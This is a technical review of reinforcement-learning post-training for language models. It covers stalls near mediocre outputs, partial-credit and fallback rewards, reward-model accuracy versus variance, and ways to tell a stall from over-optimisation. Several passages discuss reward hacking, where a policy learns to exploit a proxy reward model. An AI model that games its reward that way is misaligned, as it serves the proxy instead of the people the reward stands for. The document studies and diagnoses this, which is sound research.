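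These simulations have three to five outputs, with rewards set by hand. A brief search found none with hundreds of outputs. It did not cover simulations that fit a reward model to simulated preferences, so both kinds may exist. Geodesic lists the effect of more actions as an open question, including how long a suboptimal behaviour can then stay dominant.

More bad outputs make a stall longer. In the five-output example, with separate logits and a best output at 0.05, the escape time rises from about 34,000 units to more than 10^25 when the bad outputs' 45% is spread over so many texts that each has a negligible probability. If REINFORCE with a step size of 0.1 followed that path, it would draw the best output about nine times in its first million samples.

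Shared features could undo this completely, since bad texts with the same feature vector would behave like a single bad output. Language models are somewhere between fully separate logits and fully shared features, and simulations with five separate logits can't show where.

A more informative experiment would raise the number of outputs from five to perhaps 100,000 while keeping the total starting probabilities of best, mediocre and bad outputs fixed. It would also vary how similar the outputs' features are. It would compare group sizes of 1, 8 and 64 with no baseline, RLOO and GRPO, using the same total number of samples. Each setting would need hundreds of runs, because the share of runs that never draw a best output matters as much as the average time to reach one.

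The reward could then come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to noisy comparisons between outputs of the starting policy. Varying the number of comparisons would change the size of the reward model's errors, and a control with random errors of the same size would show whether their pattern matters. The best output is again the difficult case because it is rare. With a starting probability of one in a million, it would appear in about two of every million comparisons, so its score would depend almost entirely on how the reward model rates outputs with similar features.

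## Language-model experiments with rule-checked rewards

A program can check whether a response starts with a verb or whether an answer equals 117. Training on such a check needs no reward model, so the reward contains no learned errors. The policy still generates texts of hundreds of tokens, and each update still relies on a few dozen samples per prompt. These experiments therefore test the effects of sampling noise and a huge output space without reward-model error.

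Language-model experiments are harder to interpret than simulations in one respect. In a simulation with a separate logit for each output, training can raise any output's probability directly. A language model may stay with a half-right behaviour because it rarely samples the fully right one, or because the right one is difficult, meaning that success on one prompt does little to help on the next. To distinguish rarity from difficulty, an experiment has to keep the task fixed and change either the score of the half-right behaviour or the starting probability of the right one.

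### Two constraints and partial credit

Shang and colleagues compared two rewards on 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests to chatbots. They appended the same two instructions to every prompt, both taken from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint that a response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They treated the all-or-nothing reward as the ground truth, so the partial-credit reward made the error behind their Corollary 1 when it gave 0.5 to a bad output that satisfied only one constraint.

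The experiments used three small instruction-tuned models, each trained with GRPO and no KL penalty for 1,000 steps of 16 prompts. Each model had one pair of constraints with very different starting probabilities and one pair with similar ones.

| Model | Samples per prompt | Uneven pair | Even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96 | Start with a verb; begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Include exactly 13 numbers; put each word on a new line |
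| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | Use at least 5 pronouns; begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | Start with a verb; use at least 5 pronouns |
| OLMo-2-1B | 32 | Use at least 5 pronouns; make each sentence 5 words longer than the one before | Nest quotes three levels deep; use no word more than 10 times |

With the uneven pairs, training on partial credit could produce a policy that satisfied only the easier constraint, while training on all-or-nothing reward could produce one that satisfied both. Both rewards tended to work well with the even pairs. All three models showed this pattern.

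GRPO's advantages show the pull towards half-right responses. Suppose a group of 96 contains one fully correct response, 29 that satisfy only the easier constraint and 66 that satisfy neither. Under partial credit, the fully correct response gets an advantage of 3.4 and each half-right one gets 1.4, so the half-right responses' advantages add up to almost 12 times that of the correct one. Under all-or-nothing reward, the correct response gets 9.7 and each of the other 95 gets −0.1.

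Difficulty alone can't explain the stall, because the same model could learn the harder constraint under the all-or-nothing reward. If the two constraints were independent skills, partial credit should have worked about as well. It would first make the easier constraint nearly certain, which by itself makes fully correct responses more common, and a lone correct response would then get an advantage of 9.7 under either reward. A likely reason partial credit did worse is that, while learning the easier constraint, the policy moved towards texts in which the harder one was even rarer, as the proofs describe.

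In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments with all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. It learned nothing from groups without a fully correct response, whereas with partial credit it at least learned the easier constraint.

Runs could end differently even with the same random seed, because GPU computations aren't exactly repeatable. One run samples about 1.5 million responses. If a single correct response were enough to start the learning, a failure rate of one half would imply that each response initially had about a one in 2.2 million chance of being correct. Training probably needs several correct responses, which would make the true starting chance higher.

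Shang and colleagues tried several pairs of constraints for each model and reported representative ones. The experiment therefore shows that partial credit can stall a language model's training, but not how often this happens.

They also give two counterexamples, both with Qwen3-1.7B and a large gap between the starting probabilities:

- One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (‽), and for at least seven names from a list. The policy learned both constraints quickly under either reward.
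- The other asked for a verb at the start and for a count from 10 to 50 that prints only the multiples of 7. The policy learned both under partial credit and failed under all-or-nothing reward.

The Qwen3-1.7B pair that stalled also includes the verb constraint, so the different outcome must come from the other constraint in each pair. The multiples of 7 are the same six numbers for every prompt, so a success on one prompt probably carries over to the rest, whereas an alphabetical text needs the right first letter at every word. A large gap in starting probability is therefore not enough to cause a stall. The difficulty of the rarer behaviour also matters.

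### A safe exit that wins too early

Developers can also reward a mediocre output deliberately. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) want models to fall back on a safe action when they can't solve a task, for example by answering "I don't know" or undoing their changes to a database. The reward is 1 for success, c for the fallback and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1.

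The first test used a small image-processing network with 4 million parameters instead of a language model. The network moved through mazes on a 15 × 15 grid. In every maze, it could either reach the goal within 50 moves or take a passage that was always clear to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The network had some earlier training on both kinds of route.

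The result of RLOO depended sharply on the reward for the safe exit:

| Reward for the exit | What RLOO learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The exit's probability fell towards zero, and many attempts ended in errors |
| 0.2 | Some success remained, but it soon stopped improving and the exit was the most common outcome |
| 0.3 and above | The network always took the exit |

GRPO also collapsed to the exit at a reward of 0.4. A bonus for randomness in the network's moves didn't help. The policy still collapsed to the exit with most bonus strengths, and RLOO collapsed to errors with the largest.

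The update formula accounts for these outcomes. If success has probability p and the exit has probability f, the average reward is p + cf, so the exit's advantage is c(1 − f) − p. This is positive when

c > p / (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the success rate of real attempts, so training favours the exit when its reward exceeds the current rate. The network's overall success rate started near 0.2.

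The maze is better evidence for a stall caused by difficulty than for one caused by likelihood. If success, exit and error each had their own logit, with success starting at a probability of 0.2 and the exit earning a reward of 0.4, the success logit would rise more than five times as fast as the exit's, whatever the exit's starting probability. Yet the network collapsed to the exit within a few updates. It could raise the probability of success only by making particular moves more likely, and moves that solve one maze hit a wall in another, whereas the passage to the safe square is always clear.

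Solving mazes was difficult but learnable, since the network learned to do it under another objective. Here, the network learned the exit first because the exit was easier to learn.

Arora and colleagues explain the collapse by proving that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the total probability of all outcomes other than the dominant one. Neither their proof nor the 2020 work on softmax gravity wells covers how the policy came to favour the exit.

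The same collapse occurred with text. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with RLOO on DAPO-Math-17K, a large set of mathematics problems, with a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, and it ended up abstaining on every training problem. With the researchers' own method and the same rewards, the model solved 21% of the problems, abstained on 58%, and got 21% wrong. Half of its attempts succeeded, so attempting a problem was worth more on average than the 0.4 for abstaining.

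Problem difficulty could also explain much of this collapse. On any problem where fewer than 40% of the model's attempts succeed, abstaining earns more than trying. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so abstaining can spread from hard problems to ones that it could have learned to solve.

A third test used Minesweeper, in which a player reveals the cells of a grid while avoiding hidden mines. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the fallback was to end the game without hitting a mine or clearing the grid. With a fallback reward of 0.5, RLOO always took the fallback and never cleared a grid. With Arora and colleagues' method and the same rewards, the model cleared 77.4% of grids and hit a mine in 6.0% of games. The same model could therefore learn a much better policy than the one RLOO found, so a limit on the model's ability can't explain RLOO's result. RLOO may still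 have settled on the fallback because it was easier to learn, as in the maze. The three tests can't separate this explanation from the fallback's likelihood under the starting policy, because none of them varies that likelihood.

### An objective that keeps the pull towards success

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

J = (1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

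At c = 0 the objective only rewards success, and at c = 1 it only penalises errors. For values in between, success is best, the fallback second and an error worst, as with the original rewards.

Using log P(success) as the objective removes the factor that slows learning when success is rare. The gradient of P(success) equals P(success) times the average gradient of the log-probability over successful outputs. This average has bounded length, so the gradient of P(success) shrinks as success becomes rare. Taking the logarithm divides that gradient by P(success), which leaves only the average.

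Suppose each of the three outcomes has its own logit, c is 0.4, and the policy takes the fallback with probability 0.999 and succeeds with probability 0.001. The success logit rises at a rate of 0.0006 under expected reward and a thousand times faster, at 0.6, under the logarithmic objective. For a neural network, Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient stays above a fixed size near a suboptimal outcome if some change in the parameters would still move probability towards a better one.

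The proof covers only exact gradients, and sampling reintroduces much of the small factor. GracefulRL divides the weight of each success by the number of successes in the group, so a group without a success gives no push towards success. In the example, only about 3% of groups of 32 contain a success, so the average push is about 0.02 instead of 0.6. That is still about 30 times the push from RLOO, and the advantage grows with the group size.

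In their language-model runs on mathematics, Arora and colleagues also added 1 to the number of successes before dividing by it. This reduces the noise in the updates but halves the success term's weight when a group contains only one success.

A larger group brings GracefulRL's average update closer to the logarithmic objective but doesn't change RLOO's. In the maze, Arora and colleagues compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 samples over 5,000 steps, and larger groups gave a better trade-off between success and errors. At c = 0.8, the runs with 16 and 32 samples collapsed to the exit, while the run with 64 kept some success. The largest groups also used four times as many samples as the smallest, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

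After 20,000 steps in the maze, GracefulRL also had higher success rates and lower error rates than two other remedies: Osband's rule for damping rare failures, and an adjustable fallback reward kept below the policy's current success rate throughout training. In mathematics, the adjustable reward produced the opposite failure. The 4-billion-parameter model first learned to abstain on roughly 30% of its samples, but almost stopped abstaining around step 850.

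The logarithmic objective doesn't only change the speed of training. It also prefers a different policy. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and suppose the policy can choose only how often to attempt. Expected reward is highest if the policy always attempts when q is above c and never attempts when q is below c. The logarithmic objective agrees when q is above c, but otherwise it is highest when the share of attempts is

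(1 − c) / (1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and c = 0.4, the policy should attempt 75% of the time, even though the fallback earns twice as much. In the maze, this keeps attempts in the samples while the network improves. On a problem that the model has only a tiny chance of solving, the objective would still lead the policy to make attempts, nearly all of which would fail. This matters less with finite groups, because the term that favours success has no effect in a group with no successes.

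For the main mathematics results, Arora and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-4B-Base model on five values of c at once. A sentence at the end of each prompt set the degree of caution. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the error rate was 79.1% with prompts for c = 0 and 8.9% with the most cautious prompts (c = 0.8), while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious prompts. These results come from the same model, and the objective for c = 0 is already logarithmic, so they don't compare GracefulRL with ordinary policy gradient.

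The next table uses the reported rates to compare GracefulRL's average reward with that of a policy that always falls back.

| Task | Reward for fallback | Always fall back | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training problems, 1.7B model | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Minesweeper, 4B model | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| AIME, 4B model | 0.8 | 0.80 | At most 0.76 |

In Minesweeper, the collapsed RLOO policy earned much less reward than GracefulRL. In mathematics the difference was small, even though the collapsed model had stopped solving any problems. On AIME, a model that always abstained would have earned more reward than GracefulRL did. At c = 0.8, attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of success is above 80%, and at most two thirds of the cautious attempts succeeded. A user may well prefer a model that still solves some AIME problems, but always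 abstaining would not have been a mediocre result under this reward, so the AIME figures aren't evidence that GracefulRL escaped a stall.

### When partial credit is a stepping stone

In Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 also increased success. A model trained only on the logarithm of success cleared 67.4% of grids and hit a mine in 17.0% of games. Adding the fallback reward raised the share of grids cleared by ten percentage points. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe leads the model to board positions that are easier to finish. A fallback reward of 0.25 gave no such gain, with 66.0% of grids cleared.

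Partial credit can also help when fully correct outputs are too rare to sample. Shang and colleagues cite *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models that almost never produced a fully correct output at the start. Switching from partial to all-or-nothing rewards during training worked better than using only all-or-nothing rewards. The order matters because the switch removes the reward for half-right outputs before the policy gets stuck producing them.

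Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used much finer partial credit. In one task, the model had to produce a misspelt version of the "box of chocolates" line from *Forrest Gump*. An all-or-nothing reward required an exact match. A dense reward scored the output by its edit distance from the target, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They report that training with a dense and correct reward can teach behaviours that the starting model almost never produces.

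Under this reward, every text partway to the target is a mediocre output. Training need not stall at these texts, because a text that is one edit closer is usually similar to what the policy already writes and not much less likely. In Shang and colleagues' stalled runs, by contrast, starting a response with a verb brings it no closer to alphabetical order. This difference fits their theory for linear policies, in which a mediocre output harms training less when its features resemble those of the best output.

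Clay and colleagues built a similar dense reward for a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. A language model judged the reasoning and gave partial credit for up to five intermediate results, so the reward was not purely rule-checked. They also knew the problem's solution when they designed the reward. Developers who train on thousands of problems will seldom have such accurate partial credit.

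### Setting the starting probability

Clay and colleagues also directly tested the effect of likelihood by changing the film line's starting probability. Before reinforcement learning, they made three versions of a model. They left one unmodified. They trained another further on film quotes, 20% of which were the line, so that it produced the line more often. They trained the third against the line until its probability was almost zero.

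With the all-or-nothing reward, the version trained on the line learned quickly, and the version trained against it failed. The task and the reward were the same, so this is good evidence that the starting policy determines the outcome. It is weaker evidence that the line's initial probability alone does, because training against a line may also make it harder to relearn, and training on it may make it easier.

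Results also differed between unmodified models. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% probability of producing the line, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, failed to learn it. The two models also differ in size and generation. At 0.5%, a thousand samples would contain the line about five times on average, so rarity can explain the failure only if the run drew few samples or if each success changed the model little.

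This all-or-nothing reward has essentially two levels, so Clay and colleagues' experiment tests the effect of rare successes, not attraction to a mediocre output. The two effects need different remedies. Partial credit can help a model that never sees a success, but it can also make training stall by rewarding a mediocre output.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested which of two starting behaviours would become dominant. They fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 3 1B model on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. In half of the training examples, the response began "I am Alice", then answered correctly if the question was labelled A and refused if it was labelled B. In the other half, the response began "I am Bob", then refused questions labelled A and correctly answered those labelled B. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

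They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers but not the name. Across all five runs, the average probability of "Alice" rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the underlying questions were the same. These accuracy figures come from always choosing the model's most likely token, which exaggerates small differences between the two behaviours. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy on A doubled from 30% to 60%, as one would expect if training mainly replaced "Bob" with "Alice" and left the model's skill at answering unchanged.

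The behaviours were almost equally likely at the start and training favoured the higher-scoring one, so this experiment measures selection by reward rather than by initial likelihood. Even a very uneven start would not have drawn the model to a mediocre output, because that requires at least three levels of reward.

The same construction could test attraction if fine-tuning gave the model one behaviour that answers correctly, one that earns a middling reward and several that earn nothing. Researchers could set the correct behaviour's initial probability to 1% in some runs and 20% in others, while keeping the skill within each behaviour the same. In control runs, the middling behaviour would earn no reward. If the correct behaviour's low initial probability causes the stall, the middling reward should delay training relative to the control much more from the 1% start than from the 20% start.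 If the delay is the same from both starts, something else must cause the stall.

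## Language-model experiments with learned reward models

When training uses a learned reward model for qualities such as helpfulness, it is harder to tell whether a policy has improved. Asking people to rate thousands of outputs after every run would cost too much, so researchers usually treat a second reward model as the ground truth.

### A reward model as the ground truth

Researchers usually choose one strong reward model as the ground truth and use it to label pairs of outputs. They train a weaker reward model on those labels, train a policy on the weaker model, and score the policy's outputs with both reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is an early example.

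With this design, researchers can see exactly which pairs the proxy ranks wrongly and follow both rewards throughout training, but they can't tell whether people would like the final outputs. If both reward models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve. The reward model that stands in for the ground truth may also be unreliable on the odd texts that a policy can produce late in training.

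### Accurate rewards that taught slowly

Shang and colleagues cite *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) among several studies in which a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the policy trained on it. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow if the starting policy's outputs all get similar scores, and they tested whether reward variance could explain the results of these studies.

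Their main policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. A public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy itself. The other pairs came with the UltraFeedback prompts. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing any ranking, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

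| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

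They trained the policy with RLOO for six passes over the prompts, with three runs per reward. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

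After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was negative, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's own outputs and −0.51 on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, and the squeezed model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, lowers the correlations for accuracy.

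The results from the five trained reward models can't separate the two explanations, because variance and accuracy on the policy's own outputs rise together in the table. The squeezed reward is better evidence, since it ranks every pair correctly and the policy still learned slowly from it. However, its scores have about 2.4 times less spread than those of the highest-variance proxy, so a larger step size might have recovered some of the lost speed.

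Accuracy was still useful, because policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed across policies. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

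This slowness isn't a stall near a mediocre output, because it begins at the first step, before the policy has concentrated on anything.

### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues compared many more reward models, using 13 public ones to train four policies on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM again as the ground truth. They used RLOO with four samples per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01, made two passes over the prompts, and averaged three runs for each combination. They rescaled the rewards in every batch to the same mean and spread, so uniformly compressing a reward model's scores would not have slowed training.

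The next table gives the gain in true reward for four of the reward models. Accuracy is the share of 500 training prompts on which the reward model agreed with ArmoRM about which of two outputs was better.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
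| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 reward models but never gave the largest gain. For three of the four policies, it gave a smaller gain than RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate. InternLM2 produced the best OLMo policy but made Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 much worse than before training.

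Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare each trained policy's outputs with those of its starting policy. Llama-3.2-1B won only 0.9% of comparisons after training with InternLM2 as the reward model. Among the 13 reward models used to train Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate gave the highest win rate, at 76.9%, and the most accurate gave the lowest, at 64.6%. Each win rate comes from a single training run, but a 12-point gap over 500 prompts is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

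### Accuracy that ignores some errors

Ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which the preferred output scores highest. It counts every mistake equally, although an output with a below-average score usually loses probability even if the exact score is wrong.

Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which also counts an example as correct if every dispreferred output scores below the policy's average proxy reward for that prompt. They estimate this average from ten samples. Harm-aware accuracy thus depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

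The five-output example used throughout shows the difference. Seven of its ten pairs have different true rewards.

| Reward used for training | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | With exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | 100% | 100% | Stalls near the mediocre output |
| The mediocre output scores −1 | 57% | 100% | Moves straight to the best output |
| One bad output scores 1.5 | 71% | 71% | Ends on that bad output |

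When the mediocre output scores −1, it ties with the three bad outputs, and ranking accuracy counts those three pairs as wrong. This reward therefore has lower ranking accuracy than the one that leads to reward hacking. Harm-aware accuracy puts the two rewards in the right order. But the reward that makes training stall also gets a perfect harm-aware score, because the measure excuses some wrong rankings and never penalises a correct one, so it can't detect a stall caused by correct scores.

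Harm-aware accuracy can also miss a serious error. If the preferred output is the best one available but the reward model scores it below the policy's average, training will make it less likely. The example still counts as correct if the dispreferred output also scores below average.

Shang and colleagues measured how well each kind of accuracy predicted the ranking of the 13 reward models by gain in true reward. The next table gives Spearman rank correlations calculated from their published averages, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

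| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ranking accuracy, weighted | Harm-aware accuracy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for the two Llama policies, slightly better for OLMo and no better for Qwen3. Shang and colleagues report that every correlation in this comparison is below 0.4, though the largest is about 0.4 given the rounding in the published averages. With only 13 reward models, a correlation below roughly 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance, so none of these values is firm evidence by itself.

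They also report regret, which is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy instead of ranking accuracy cuts regret from 26% to zero for Llama-3.2-3B and from 18% to zero for Llama-3.2-1B. But regret rises from 16% to 22% for OLMo and stays at 3% for Qwen3.

These regrets depend on very few examples. In the first three cases, GRM is chosen over OffsetBias because its harm-aware accuracy is higher, by two, four and one prompts out of 500. A different sample of prompts could easily have reversed the choice.

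Harm-aware accuracy makes almost no difference for Qwen3 because that policy's initial outputs are poor. GRM ranks 75 of the 500 pairs wrongly. Harm-aware accuracy does not count 40 of these errors for Llama-3.2-3B, 23 for Llama-3.2-1B, 15 for OLMo and none for Qwen3. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction tuning, and its outputs probably score so low that hardly any UltraFeedback output falls below their average.

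### Weighting by probability

The weighted versions in the last two columns test the idea that errors on improbable outputs matter little. Each example's weight is proportional to the product of its outputs' probabilities under the starting policy. Weighting helped for OLMo, had mixed effects for Llama-3.2-1B and lowered both correlations for Qwen3.

This is weak evidence against the idea, because the weights hardly reflect how much the probabilities differ. Shang and colleagues weight each output by its average probability per token (a geometric mean) to avoid penalising long texts. If two outputs of 100 tokens have averages of 0.5 and 0.6, the second gets only 1.2 times the weight of the first, although the policy is about 80 million times as likely to produce it. Weighting by the outputs' actual probabilities would also be a problem, because one or two examples would then get nearly all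 the weight.

The choice of test examples mattered more. Shang and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark for reward models. With those accuracies, the same calculation gives correlations of −0.24 for the larger Llama, −0.40 for the smaller Llama, −0.89 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen3. For OLMo, the benchmark ranked the reward models in nearly the reverse order of their usefulness.

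### A different ground truth

Even the highest of these correlations is low, partly because ArmoRM serves as the ground truth. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B comparison with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the ground truth, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.76 for ranking accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy.

The new ground truth's similarity to some of the reward models may explain much of that increase. Five of the 13 reward models in this comparison belong to the same Skywork series as the new ground truth, and they took the top five places. None of the five had been in the top four when ArmoRM was the ground truth. RM-Gemma-2B fell from third place to twelfth. Reward models from one series probably share training data and errors, so a policy trained on one of them can score well on another without being better by human standards.

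Changing the prompts instead to those in WildChat-IF, another collection of chatbot requests, gave a less encouraging result. With ArmoRM again as the ground truth, the correlations for Llama-3.2-1B were −0.27 for ranking accuracy and −0.15 for harm-aware accuracy.

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the order somewhat better under both ground truths and both sets of prompts. It remains unclear how useful either measure is in absolute terms, because that varies so much with the stand-in.

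### Which outputs gained probability

Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both compare average rewards, but neither group reports which outputs became more likely during these runs. A small gain in true reward could mean that the policy drifted to mediocre outputs, but it could also come from low reward variance, reward hacking or a run that was too short. Any claim that such drift occurred in these runs is therefore an inference from the theory.

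The better results for harm-aware accuracy support the claim that wrong scores below the average do little harm. That claim follows directly from the sign of the advantage and would hold even if policies never stalled near mediocre outputs, so the results don't settle whether such stalling occurs.

Shang and colleagues' runs were also short for this purpose. They made two passes over the prompts and drew four samples per prompt in each, so training used eight outputs per prompt in total. If 5% of a policy's answers to some prompt are excellent, the chance of never sampling one for that prompt is about two in three. Any progress towards such answers then has to come from training on other prompts.

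Stalls may be less common with learned rewards than with the pairs of constraints in the previous section. A reward model gives a continuous score, and a slightly better answer is often a small rewrite of one the policy already produces. This resembles the edit-distance reward, where training could move towards the target through partly correct texts. A stall is more plausible if the best answers require a different approach, such as asking a clarifying question when the policy almost always guesses.

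Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, trained with GRPO in a setup close to that of Razin and colleagues and measured the policy's entropy, which is low when the policy concentrates on a few choices. Entropy fell during training. Falling entropy is expected in a stall, but it also occurs when a policy concentrates on excellent outputs or on ones that exploit the reward model.

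Tomihari attributes the fall partly to similarity among the model's internal features. A language model turns the text so far into a feature vector before choosing each token. The vectors for different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. Tomihari proves that if no two vectors point in opposing directions, one component of the update from a rewarded token raises that token more than any other, whatever text comes before it.

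That result applies to single samples with positive reward. If all outputs had the same positive reward, the updates would average to zero, so positive rewards alone can't explain a steady loss of diversity. Differences in reward, or the random drift seen in the simulations with tied actions, must also contribute.

A more direct test would introduce the beneficial error on purpose. Researchers could train one policy on a strong reward model's own scores. They could train a second on the same scores, but with outputs that score above the starting average and well below the best marked down to the level of poor outputs. They could train a third with equally large changes to the scores of randomly chosen outputs. If mediocre outputs cause a stall, the second policy should reach a high true reward, as measured by the unaltered scores, before the other two.

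Researchers could also save a few hundred outputs per prompt from the starting policy, score them with the ground truth model, and recompute their probabilities at every checkpoint. If the policy drifted toward mediocre outputs, the middling texts would become more likely relative to the best ones early in training. This takes little compute, because calculating the probability of a saved text doesn't require generating new text. Exact texts can become less likely because the policy's style has changed, so researchers should compare groups of texts with similar styles.

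### Telling a stall from over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton study over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. In an ordinary stall, the true reward stops rising but doesn't fall, and the proxy reward levels off with it. Razin and colleagues' longer runs show signs of over-optimisation, since the true reward sometimes fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. Where the true reward only levelled off, the cause is less certain.

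Average reward alone isn't enough to identify the cause of a plateau. It helps to log how much proxy scores vary among outputs for the same prompt, and to keep a large sample of the starting policy's outputs for comparison.

| Cause | Proxy reward | True reward | Spread of proxy scores within a prompt | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall near a mediocre output | Rises, then flattens | Rises, then flattens | Shrinks to almost nothing | The best saved outputs still score higher |
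| Policy has found the best output | Rises, then flattens | Rises, then flattens | Shrinks to almost nothing | No saved output scores higher |
| Low reward variance | Barely rises from the start | Barely rises from the start | Small from the start | Scores with more spread speed up training |
| KL penalty balances the reward | Rises, then flattens | Usually flattens | Remains | Reward minus penalty is nearly equal for all outputs |
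| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Varies | KL divergence usually keeps growing |

Under the best policy for a given KL penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every output, so the expected gradient is zero even though the rewards still differ. Training also plateaus when the learning rate decays to zero, and restarting from the last checkpoint with a higher rate would show whether this is the cause.

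True reward can fall when a policy over-optimises the proxy reward, or when it stalls near a bad output that has a middling proxy score. In both cases, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

InternLM2's effect on Llama-3.2-1B could be over-optimisation or a stall. Over-optimisation seems more likely because the loss was so large and nearly every output became worse, but final scores can't show which occurred. Researchers could use InternLM2 to score the starting policy's best outputs and the trained policy's current ones. Further training on InternLM2 will not help if it scores the bad new outputs higher. If it scores the old ones higher, the policy may be in a stall that longer training could end.

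These comparisons work best prompt by prompt, because an average over prompts can combine different problems. Suppose the true reward rises by 0.3 on half of the prompts and falls by 0.3 on the other half, where the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. The average true reward stays flat while the average proxy reward rises, and the run seems to have just stopped improving.
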